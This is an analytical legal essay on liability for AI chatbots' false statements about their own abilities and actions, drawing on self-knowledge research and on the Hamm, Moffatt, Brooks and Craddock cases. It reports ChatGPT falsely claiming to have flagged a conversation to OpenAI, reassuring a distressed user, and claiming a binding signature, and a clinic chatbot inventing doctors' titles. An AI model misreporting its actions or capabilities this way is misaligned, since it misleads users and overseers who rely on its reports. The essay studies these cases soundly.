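# When an AI model's statements about its own abilities count as material misrepresentations

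## What models say about themselves, and what makes a statement a misrepresentation

AI models that answer questions in ordinary language also answer questions about themselves, including what they can do, what they have just done, and how likely they are to get something right. Some of those answers are false, and people act on them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it can email a finished report to an accountant before a filing deadline that night. The chatbot replies, "Yes, I can do that," but the product has no email function. The user relies on the answer, the accountant never receives the report, and the tax office charges a penalty for late filing.

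Whether the user has a claim against anyone depends largely on the law of misrepresentation, which covers false or misleading statements for which a speaker may be responsible. Judges developed this law for human speakers. It rests on human intention and agency, as Young (2026) writes in *When chatbots mislead*, and both concepts are hard to apply to autonomous AI systems. A single reply may also involve two companies. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to users in a product. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a bank that uses OpenAI's model for help chat on its website is only a deployer.

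### Five kinds of statement

A model's statements about itself fall into five kinds, which differ in what it takes to check them.

- Present functions and past actions: "I have sent the report." A record of what the software did settles the matter.
- Forecasts of success: "I can do this reliably." Only repeated trials on similar tasks show whether this is right.
- Qualifications and identity: "I am a licensed doctor." Anyone can look up a licence in a public register.
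- Explanations of its own reasoning: "I picked this fund because its fees are the lowest." Checking this means measuring what happened inside the model.
- Promises: "I will remind you on Friday." The test at the time of speaking is whether the speaker meant to perform, which is an awkward thing to ask about software.

Some statements fit more than one of these kinds. If a user asks a model to send an email, the reply "Yes, I can do that" may mean that the product has an email function, which is a present fact, or that the model will complete the task, which is a forecast. Courts are more willing to impose liability for false statements of present fact than for failed predictions, so the outcome can depend heavily on which meaning a reasonable user would take.

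Chatbots do make such false statements in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers used a language model to sort the messages under 28 labels, one of which covers chatbots misrepresenting their capabilities, including by making promises they cannot keep. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Because these conversations had gone badly wrong, the figure can't be used to estimate how common such claims are among ordinary users.

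### Why models describe themselves wrongly

A language model learns from a very large body of writing, and its developer then adjusts it with feedback on its answers. It learns to describe itself through the same process by which it learns to describe anything else. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that a model that imitates human text also reproduces human misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model could similarly pick up the general impression that AI assistants can send email, and tell a user that it can do so even when the product they are using cannot.

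Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how much of a model's self-description is about that particular model. They measured how twelve models and variants from six laboratories behaved in nine evaluations, then asked each model to predict its own results. One evaluation recorded how often a model dropped a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give way in any subject. The researchers scored predictions by correlation, where 1 means the predictions track the measured rates perfectly and 0 means they do not track them at all. The models' predictions about themselves scored 0.04 on average when they were given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were shown the exact test questions.

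As a control, Blandfort and Pawar asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". These answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well (0.28) as its answers about itself did, and other models' answers about *themselves* predicted it better still (0.35). The one consistent effect of putting "you" in the question was that models described themselves more favourably, giving rates of harmful behaviour that were 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The newest and largest models in the study were no more accurate about themselves than the small ones.

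Models' self-reports about which academic subjects they would do well in scored 0.06, while the average of other models' measured results scored 0.83. A company could therefore have collected good evidence about what a model can do, but the model's own account did not provide it. The study covered exam performance and behavioural tendencies, not product features such as an email button. It supports the view that models' self-descriptions are mostly general knowledge about AI assistants, but provides little evidence about how often models invent functions.

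A model can claim functions it doesn't have when it lacks accurate information about the software connected to it. A model takes in text and returns text, so it can send email only if the deployer has connected an email service. It has information about that connection only if the deployer's software supplies it, usually as a list of tools placed before the conversation. If the list is missing or out of date, the model bases its claims on what assistants can generally do. Statements about past actions have the same problem. If a mail server rejects a message and the software does not pass the error back, the model can say "I have sent the report" because it has no information that the message failed.

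A developer cannot ensure that a model describes its abilities correctly by training it to give a fixed answer, because the correct answer depends on the product. A model that says it can send email is right in an office suite with a mail connection and wrong on a bank's help page. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the company that supplies a model may see little of how others deploy it, and the deployer may see little of how people use it. Even a model with an accurate list of its tools may misjudge how well it will use them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident about its own success.

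### What a court asks

A claim for misrepresentation comes down to five questions. The details vary by country and by type of claim.

A model is not a legal person, so the claimant has to show that its output counts as the statement of a person or a company, a step called attribution. English courts have not yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on someone's behalf, according to Enyo Law's summary of a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The taskforce is an industry-led group whose statements are not law, though Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier ones. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that, in the taskforce's view, a court would probably treat the output of a chatbot on a business's website as a statement by the business. Someone who only passes on text labelled as AI output, with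 no knowledge or belief about its content, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

A statement can mislead without being false. Suppose a chatbot says that it can send email, but it can send only to addresses inside the user's own company. A user who needs to email an outside accountant has been told a half-truth, a statement that is true as far as it goes but leaves out a needed qualification. California's model jury instructions cover this case in *CACI No. 1901. Concealment* (2025), under which a speaker who discloses some facts and intentionally withholds others may be liable if the result is deceptive. The law is generally more lenient towards a pure omission, where nobody has said anything about the matter.

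A statement is material if a reasonable person would consider the matter important when deciding what to do. The chatbot's "yes" is clearly material, because a user who heard "no" would have sent the report by hand.

Fraud requires scienter, which means knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is true. Other claims require less. Applying scienter to a model raises the question of whether software believes anything. Evans and colleagues proposed to avoid that question by separating honesty, where a system says only what it believes, from truthfulness, where it says only what is true. An outsider can check truthfulness without determining what the system believes. Existing law avoids the question by looking instead at the state of mind of the people and companies behind the model.

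*Did anyone rely on the statement and suffer a loss as a result?* Reliance means acting on a statement because one believes it. Under California's *CACI No. 1907. Reliance* (2025), the statement must have substantially influenced the claimant, who would probably not have acted the same way without it, but it need not have been the only reason. The reliance must also be reasonable. In National Magazine, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman doubted whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI that one knows to be unreliable. That doubt is stronger for a difficult tax question than for a question about whether a product has an email function, which most users would expect the product to answer correctly.

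### Three levels of fault

The bodies of law that matter most here differ chiefly in how much fault they require.

| Body of law | Fault required | Must someone have relied and lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (deceit) | The speaker knew the statement was false, or was reckless about its truth | Yes |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The speaker had no reasonable grounds for believing it, even if the belief was honest | Yes |
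| US federal consumer-protection law | None among the basic elements | No; it is enough that the statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point |

Fraud is the hardest to prove. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1900. Intentional Misrepresentation* (2024) requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and intended the claimant to rely on it. In the email example, nobody at the company saw the reply before the user did, so nobody there knew that this particular sentence was false. According to Enyo Law, the UK taskforce's view is that deceit is still possible if the AI's developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. A deployer that kept the model running while its logs recorded the same false "yes" every day for months would be much closer to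 recklessness than one that had never had a complaint.

Under *CACI No. 1902. False Promise* (2025), a claimant must show that the speaker did not intend to keep the promise when making it, and a broken promise alone does not prove that. This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot's "I will remind you on Friday", because the company usually has no intention about that reminder either way. A claimant may do better to argue that the promise implied a present fact, that the product can send reminders, though not every type of legal claim can rest on an implied fact.

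Negligent misrepresentation does not require the speaker to know that the statement is false. Under *CACI No. 1903. Negligent Misrepresentation* (2025), a speaker who honestly believed a false statement is still liable if they had no reasonable grounds for believing it. If the belief was honest and reasonable, the misrepresentation is innocent and the speaker is not liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Arizona's courts follow a rule that vLex's *§ 6.6.5 Negligent Misrepresentation* quotes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The rule covers false information that a business supplies to guide others in their business transactions, and liability depends on whether the business took reasonable care in obtaining or communicating that information.

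Both versions direct attention to what the company did before the chatbot made the statement. Slaughter and May report that the UK taskforce would look for carelessness in design, testing and deployment rather than in the output itself. On that approach, Blandfort and Pawar's results matter to the company as well as to the user, because a deployer whose only evidence of a model's abilities is the model's own statements has weak grounds for letting it make them. A claim for negligent misrepresentation has already succeeded against a chatbot's deployer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts how, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. That statement concerned the airline's fares rather than the chatbot's abilities, but the elements of negligent misrepresentation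 do not limit the claim to either subject.

US federal consumer-protection law requires even less. Under the policy statement of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive business practices, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the point is material (FTC, 1983). The agency need not prove that anyone was deceived, or anything about the speaker's state of mind. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI systems that suppress accurate answers, and took comments until the end of that month. According to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026), technical errors and hallucinations, meaning false outputs that a model produces by mistake, would not automatically break the law under the draft.

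The same words can be unlawful under one body of law and lawful under another because the elements differ. Suppose the chatbot never says that it can send email but asks, "Which address should I send it to?" The FTC counts implied claims, so the question could be deceptive. In California, an implied assertion of fact is not enough for negligent misrepresentation, so a user who sued on that basis might lose. In English law, a claim for misrepresentation in contract, as Young defines it, needs a false statement that leads someone to enter into a contract. A user who had subscribed months before the chatbot's answer would have to sue in negligence or deceit instead.

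### When the company and its model disagree

A company also makes statements about its model in advertisements, help pages and terms of service. An employee writes the help page for a particular product, someone may review it, and every visitor reads the same words. The model composes a new answer for each user, and the answer can change with the wording of the question. Nobody checks the model's answers against the company's statements during the conversation, so the two can contradict each other. The assistant may offer to send an email although the company wrote in its help page that it cannot. Or the company may advertise a new function, and the model, which has no information about it, may tell users that no such function exists.

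Most enforcement so far has concerned companies' own statements. Inside Privacy (2026) describes the FTC's earlier AI initiatives as largely about allegedly deceptive claims for what AI products could do. These claims are easier to handle because the company plainly made them and can say what evidence it had at the time. No employee writes a model's statement about itself, so a claimant must first show that the statement is attributable to the company, and then show what the company knew or should have known about it.

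An accurate help page may not protect the company. Since 1983, the FTC has held that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline, and that routine disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. A user who has just read "Yes, I can do that" has little reason to check the help page. General warnings that a chatbot may be wrong have carried more weight in at least one case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit that a Georgia court decided in 2025. The law firm Benesch considers such warnings, along with OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, reasons why the claim failed. But defamation has its own fault rules, and a warning that answers may contain mistakes is much less specific than a statement that the product cannot send email.

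## The Hamm clinic chatbot: whose statement it is

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in western Germany, held that false answers given by a chatbot on a company's website were the company's own commercial conduct. The answers were about two doctors rather than the chatbot, so applying the court's reasoning to a model's statements about itself requires some care.

The defendant, Aesthetify GmbH, sells beauty treatments such as Botox injections. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Neither is a *Facharzt*, a doctor who has completed recognised specialist training in a field and passed the examination.

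### Three questions to a chatbot

The claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. According to the judgment, a user asked the chatbot three questions on 3 April 2025. The chatbot said yes when asked whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked which specialist title they held, it said both were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When asked simply whether they were specialists, it said they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. Each answer ended with an offer of an appointment. All three answers were false, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany.

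Aesthetify's website had never given the directors a specialist title, though at some point it had advertised the titles of other doctors who worked or had worked there. Aesthetify said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web pages and FAQs. The association could neither confirm nor deny this. If Aesthetify was right, the chatbot produced false titles from accurate text. It may have transferred the other doctors' titles to the directors, but the court did not examine how the error arose.

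A week later the association sent a warning letter. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once and had it reworked. The prompt, the text that the software gives the model before each conversation, now included an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt". A keyword filter then removed the word from any answer that still contained it. Aesthetify admitted the error, which it called a regrettable technical oversight, but refused to sign an undertaking with a penalty for any repetition. Under German law, a company normally has to sign one to remove the risk of repetition, so the association could still sue.

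The court prohibited Aesthetify from making the three claims again, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ordered it to pay €260 for the cost of the letter. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as liable, but the order is against the company.

### Why the answers were the company's own

Germany's Unfair Competition Act prohibits misleading commercial acts that are likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A commercial act has to be somebody's conduct, and Aesthetify's main defence was that the chatbot's answers were not the company's conduct. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and that nobody at the company controlled individual answers. It also argued that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards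 had caused the error.

The judges began by reasoning that conduct includes acting through technical means. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had ruled on software that generated contracts from a customer's answers to a questionnaire. It treated the drafting as an act of the company behind the software, although no employee helped draft any individual contract. The Hamm court acknowledged that this generator assembled passages that people had written, while Aesthetify's chatbot might compose its own. It did not think the difference mattered, because both programs handled each request without human help.

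The court next found that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot, because the company ran it and set the limits within which it answered. The court took the company's ability to stop the false answers easily after receiving the letter as proof of this control. An operator has control in this sense if it sets the system going and can give it specific instructions, even if nobody approves individual answers.

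A later repair is sound evidence of control but would be weaker evidence of carelessness, because a fault is easier to fix once somebody has pointed it out. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant cannot use a later repair to prove negligence, but can use it to prove that the defendant had control or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes the point.

The court rejected the argument from opacity. It accepted that outsiders cannot follow how the chatbot reaches an answer, and that no human decides on any particular answer. But people at Aesthetify and its contractor had decided to put this chatbot on the website in this form, so the inability to say which component failed was no defence for the company.

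Aesthetify also relied on the rules for online marketplaces, whose operators are liable for a trader's unlawful offers only if they have breached a duty to check or intervene. The court rejected this argument because those rules concern wrongs by third parties, and it did not consider a company's own chatbot a third party. On this main ground, the judges did not have to consider whether Aesthetify had been careful.

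The judges also considered an alternative ground and found that Aesthetify would have lost on that basis too. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously care whether the doctor is a specialist, because botched procedures can do lasting harm. The company knew this, since it had advertised the titles of its other doctors. A careful operator would have expected visitors to ask the chatbot about this and realised that it might invent an answer about two directors who were well known from the media. Preventing this was easy, so Aesthetify should have done it before launch.

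The court did not decide whether an operator is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions, because it found that the three questions were neither slanted nor leading. That reading is fairly generous, since one question contained the title that the chatbot then confirmed, and another assumed that the two doctors held some title. If such questions count as neutral, any exception for slanted questions would cover deliberate manipulation but not ordinary questions from customers who want to confirm something they already half believe.

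The court allowed its judgment to be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice because the case depended on new legal questions about attribution, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In June 2026, CMS listed the judgment as not final, and DLA Piper wrote that the case remained on appeal.

### If consumers know that AI makes mistakes

Aesthetify also argued that the chatbot's answers could not affect a consumer's decision, as a false statement must to break the Act. The company said the public knows that AI chatbots make mistakes, so people check what a chatbot tells them before they act on it. It said they would also look at the doctors' profiles on the same website, which were accurate. This argument would protect a company even if the chatbot's answers counted as the company's own statements.

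The argument is a serious one, because reasonable people give less weight to a source they know is unreliable. It also grows stronger as the public learns more about AI errors. But if it succeeded, it would succeed for nearly every chatbot answer on any subject, and a company would be legally safer with a chatbot everybody knew was bad than with one people trusted.

The court rejected this argument. It found no general experience that consumers distrust chatbots in this way, and thought that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they see machines as less prone to error than people. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website to communicate with customers if those customers distrusted the chatbot's answers.

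The first reason is a claim about public attitudes, which can change, and the court cited no research to support it. The second does not depend on surveys, but it is not conclusive either, because a company might install a chatbot only to take bookings. This chatbot, however, answered questions about the doctors and then offered an appointment, so the company was using its answers to win customers and could not easily argue that no sensible customer would believe them.

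There is also a simpler objection, which the court did not make. Knowing that a source is sometimes wrong is different from knowing that it is wrong now, and an unreliable answer can still change a decision. Suppose a patient thinks it equally likely that the two doctors are specialists or that they are not. Suppose the patient also knows that the chatbot would say "yes" 95% of the time if they were, and 20% of the time if they were not. After a "yes", the probability that they are specialists is

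0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

Even after the patient fully allows for the chatbot's errors, their estimate still rises from 50% to 83%, which may well be enough for them to book. The answer would leave the estimate unchanged only if the chatbot answered "yes" equally often whether or not "yes" was correct. To prove that known unreliability removes materiality altogether, a company would have to show that consumers regard its chatbot's answers as worthless.

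Materiality depends on what a reasonable user believes. Some of a model's statements about itself may be close to worthless, as Blandfort and Pawar's results on academic subjects suggest, but few users have read the research. A person who knows that chatbots invent legal cases may still assume that a chatbot can say correctly whether it can send email.

### Canada, California and England

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* reached a similar result two years earlier in a different way. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death and asked for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's chatbot had said was possible. The airline refused. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", as Business Law Today reports, but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal did not see why a customer should have to check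 one part of the airline's website against another. In February 2024 it awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

In the passage of the decision quoted by Lerners, a Canadian law firm, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal commented that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity, a claim that many accounts of the case attribute to the airline itself. The tribunal called the submission remarkable and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

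*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told a mailing list of lawyers that it was a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as a modest extension of earlier law on automated tools that follow a fixed program. In the Hamm judgment, the court examined attribution in more depth, explaining why a program that composes its own answers should be treated like one that does not.

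DLA Piper suggests that the two cases may point to a trend in which courts in effect hold companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their chatbots tell website visitors. This fits the main ground in Hamm, where the remedy was an order to stop and nobody had to prove a loss. It fits *Moffatt* less well, because Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation and the tribunal held the airline liable for being careless about its chatbot's accuracy, as Baker Botts' *Chatbots and Liability* reports. A company with good testing records could have used them in its defense in Canada, but they would not have helped it on the main ground in Hamm.

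California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, addresses the autonomy argument directly. It applies when a claimant alleges harm from an AI system that the defendant developed, modified or used. According to DLA Piper's summary, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. This rule would apply to Aesthetify's claim that its chatbot worked autonomously. It less clearly applies to a company's claim that it never made the statement at all, because the claimant in a misrepresentation case has to prove that the defendant made the statement, and AB 316 only removes a defence.

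In England, the guidance so far comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Its central question is whether a business holds the chatbot out to the public as communicating on its behalf. Whittaker, who sat in the expert group behind the statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a business that does so will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation. A business may also become responsible if it represents, expressly or by implication, that the chatbot's statements are correct, or if it adopts a particular statement as its own.

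HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* sets out the fuller reasoning in the taskforce's consultation draft. Vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee's wrongs, is unavailable because an AI system is not a person who can commit a wrong. It is easiest to attribute a chatbot's statements to the business when its answers are fixed in advance or the business presents it as its authorised representative. For a system that composes its own answers, the draft suggested that a closer comparison might be someone who passes on information from another source. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement stayed very close to the draft, and the main changes it lists concern other topics, such as defamation and causation.

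The German and English approaches lead to the same result for a clinic's or an airline's own help chat, and probably also for an office suite whose chatbot wrongly says that it can send email. The results could differ where a company controls a chatbot but takes care not to present it as speaking for the company. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, advise businesses to tell users that a chatbot's views are not those of the organisation. Such a notice could weaken the case for holding out in England, depending on how much weight courts give to warnings, but it would not change the company's control over the chatbot, on which the Hamm court relied.

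### A general-purpose model

Attribution is harder for a product such as ChatGPT, which answers questions on almost any subject. A visitor to an airline's website reasonably takes the chatbot to be giving the airline's information. Few people think OpenAI vouches for each answer ChatGPT gives about mushrooms or medieval history.

The American case that best supports treating such a company as a publisher is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose what to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of the books it publishes, and because the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley discuss the case in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI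 Speech?* (2023), which examines how existing American law might apply to harmful text from language models.

The comparison is partly sound. A model's developer, like a publisher, makes available far more text than it could check, and a duty to guarantee all of it might lead the developer to withhold much useful text. But people outside Putnam wrote the encyclopedia and had their own responsibility for its contents, whereas only the companies behind a model could answer for what it writes. The court in *Winter* also accepted that a publisher could take on a duty by guaranteeing a book's accuracy, and it suggested that software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed might count as a product.

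The comparison with a publisher is weakest when the statement is about the product itself. A publisher may know nothing about mushrooms, but it knows whether its book has an index. If the jacket promised an index that the book lacked, the publisher could hardly reply that it has no duty to check what authors write. A model's claim that it can send email is closer to the jacket's promise than to the book's contents.

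Jasper Wong, writing in *Counsel* magazine, reaches a related conclusion through the English law of negligence. Under two Supreme Court decisions of 2021, a court asks what risks the defendant's duty was meant to cover. Wong argues that, for a chatbot, the answer depends heavily on the provider's representations about what the chatbot can do. A company that markets an "intelligent assistant" may owe its users roughly the standard of care expected of a human secretary. Wong also asks which of the chatbot's own representations should count.

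Wong expects courts to consider all the representations, including the chatbot's, in the light of their purpose. He rejects counting only the contract and the provider's fixed warnings, because a general disclaimer could then reduce the duty to nothing, which would be odd for a human who gave detailed medical advice for a fee. Nor would he count everything the chatbot said, since a user could then enlarge the provider's duty by manipulating the chatbot into claiming to be a doctor. On his approach, an unprompted "I can check your contract for errors" could help to define what the provider has taken on, but a claim that a user had extracted by trickery would count for little. English courts could also use this approach to handle the slanted questions that the Hamm court set aside.

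At first sight, the taskforce's view of developers is less favourable to claimants. According to HSF Kramer, the draft said that a developer generally needs to know that people are likely to act on the information for a known purpose. The developer of a general-use model who is unaware of a particular use is therefore much less exposed than one who builds a product to order. That reasoning protects OpenAI against many claims over ChatGPT's answers about tax or mushrooms, but it gives less protection when ChatGPT describes its own abilities, because every provider knows that users ask what its product can do and use the answer to decide whether to rely on it for a task.

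Wong points out that someone who loses a modest sum because of a chatbot would rarely find it worthwhile to sue a company like OpenAI. Germany's system avoids this problem because a registered consumer association can obtain an order without finding a customer who lost money.

### From the doctors' titles to the chatbot's own abilities

Attribution carries over most easily to a chatbot's statements about itself. The Hamm court's reasoning about technical means and control does not depend on the subject of the answer, so a clinic that is responsible when its chatbot misdescribes the doctors is also responsible when the chatbot misdescribes itself. The Unfair Competition Act covers misleading information about the main characteristics of goods and services as well as about a trader's qualifications, and it applies to conduct both before and after a sale. A false "I have booked your appointment"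 could therefore fall under the Act if it is capable of affecting a consumer's decision.

Questions about an assistant's abilities are, if anything, easier to foresee than the questions in the Hamm case. The court had to explain why Aesthetify should have expected questions about its directors' titles, but no such explanation is needed for "Can you book this for me?", which is among the first things people ask an assistant. The model's opacity is no better a defence here than it was for Aesthetify, since the operator still chose to let the model answer.

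Aesthetify's easy fix works less well for a chatbot's claims about what it can do. Its directors knew that they had no specialist title, and a filter on one unusual noun was enough to stop the claim. A company that deploys a chatbot also knows whether it has connected an email service, and it can put an accurate list of functions in the prompt. The list is a cruder fix than Aesthetify's, but a filter cannot remove the words "I can" from every answer. To prevent false claims about past actions, the company also has to make sure that the software reports failures back to the model.

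When a model forecasts its own success, for example by claiming to reconcile accounts reliably, the company does not know whether the forecast is accurate unless it has run trials. An instruction could stop the model from promising reliability, just as Aesthetify's new prompt made its chatbot neutral about titles, but it could not supply the missing information about which tasks the model would complete. Similarly, the company could not correct the model's explanation of its reasoning without first measuring what happened inside the model. Under the Hamm reasoning, both kinds of statement would be the company's own, but it would remain unclear what the company should have known when the model made them.

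## ChatGPT's claims to have reported a conversation and signed a contract

Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, spent more than 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory. The chatbot told him that the theory was revolutionary and could break the encryption that protects global payments, and he wrote to warn security agencies in the United States and Canada. He began to doubt the theory after describing it to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was real near zero. Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, and ChatGPT falsely said that it had.

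### The report that nobody received

Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on Brooks's behalf, quotes the exchanges. ChatGPT first said that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". In another conversation, it said that his expressions of distress automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When Brooks asked it to prove this, it only made more claims of the same kind, saying that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session" and that OpenAI's staff would review the conversation.

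Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the whole conversation, which was about a million words long. He knew from his four years at the company that ChatGPT had no such function, but its claims were so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added one after he left. When he asked, the company confirmed that it had not, according to Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

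According to Adler's analysis, reported by Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, OpenAI has a system that flags problematic conversations, but ChatGPT cannot access it. ChatGPT therefore had no basis for its claim about automatic flags, whether or not the system had flagged Brooks's conversation.

"I will escalate this" is a promise, while "flags have been submitted" describes a completed action, and both imply that ChatGPT has a reporting function. The claim that flags were submitted is the easiest to disprove, because OpenAI can check whether a report arrived. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. That reply did not address the false claims about reporting.

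### What Brooks's lawyers pleaded

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. Brooks makes five claims in his amended complaint of November 2025: strict product liability for defective design and for failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. None is a claim for misrepresentation. In the unfair competition claim, Brooks alleges that OpenAI "misrepresented core safety capabilities to induce consumer reliance", but that allegation concerns how the company marketed GPT-4o, the model he was using. ChatGPT's false claims about reporting appear only in the complaint's account of the facts.

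The suit became part of a coordinated proceeding in the California courts on 3 February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

Brooks's lawyers may have left out misrepresentation because of the order of events. By their account, the damage to his career, reputation, finances and relationships was already done when he broke free of the delusion, and he asked ChatGPT to report itself only after he had started to break free. Misrepresentation requires a loss caused by reliance, and ChatGPT's false claims to have reported the conversation could not have caused the preceding weeks of harm. The claims also did not stop Brooks from contacting OpenAI,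 because he emailed its support staff as well. Under product liability, he can sue over the chatbot's behaviour as a whole, without tracing a loss to any one sentence.

An earlier statement would have fitted a misrepresentation claim better in this respect. On 13 May, Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in some kind of role play, and it answered, "No, I'm not roleplaying". He carried on, and alleges that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and received reassurance each time. If he could show that he would have stopped after an honest answer, he could connect the statement to much of his loss. But the parties could argue at length about what role-playing means for a language model and whether the answer was false, whereas it is clear what submitting a report means.

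### The contract to tell the truth

The claimant in *Craddock v. OpenAI*, filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 7 July 2026, alleges misrepresentation. She owns a bridal design business and bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 to help with strategy and documents. She says ChatGPT drafted defective confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026).

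She alleges that one night in July 2025 she questioned ChatGPT's truthfulness from midnight until five in the morning. She asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and to keep her information confidential. ChatGPT produced what it presented as an electronic signature and claimed that it was binding under the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN). She claims that OpenAI made negligent and intentional misrepresentations about ChatGPT's capabilities, broke consumer-protection laws in California and Colorado, and breached the contract that ChatGPT had tried to sign.

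The contract claim faces several obstacles. E-SIGN prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because it is electronic or because software took part in forming it. But the Act applies to software only where its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", so it leaves open whether ChatGPT could commit OpenAI to anything. Under ordinary agency law, a person's apparent authority to sign for a company has to come from something the company did, such as giving that person the title of sales manager, and not from the person's own claim to have it. Craddock would therefore need to point to OpenAI's own conduct, and selling a subscription to a writing assistant is weak evidence that the assistant may sign contracts for OpenAI. She may also have to show what she gave in return for the new promises, since she was already paying for the service.

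Craddock's misrepresentation claim doesn't depend on the contract being valid. If the signature bound nobody, the statement that it was binding was false, and that would matter to a business owner deciding whether to share unreleased designs. Reliance is harder to establish. Craddock asked for the contract because she already doubted ChatGPT, and an assurance of honesty from a source she distrusts adds little, since a dishonest source would give it too. She alleges that her reliance was reasonable because OpenAI designed ChatGPT to communicate with authority in the first person.

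Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told Daily Journal that a court would weigh the alleged defect against how a fix would affect the product. That comparison favours Craddock on ChatGPT's claim to have signed the contract. Making every answer about contract law correct would leave the model much less useful, if it were possible at all, but stopping it from claiming to sign for OpenAI would not make it any less useful.

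### Promises that a speaker cannot keep

A claimant who sues over a promise for breach of contract, rather than for deception, need not show that the speaker was dishonest or careless. A builder who agrees to finish a house by June but lacks the workers to do it is in breach even if he sincerely meant to finish. Courts sometimes excuse a party whose performance was impossible from the start, but generally not one who had reason to know of the problem. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT could not guarantee the truth of its answers, so inability would be a poor defence if there were a contract at all.

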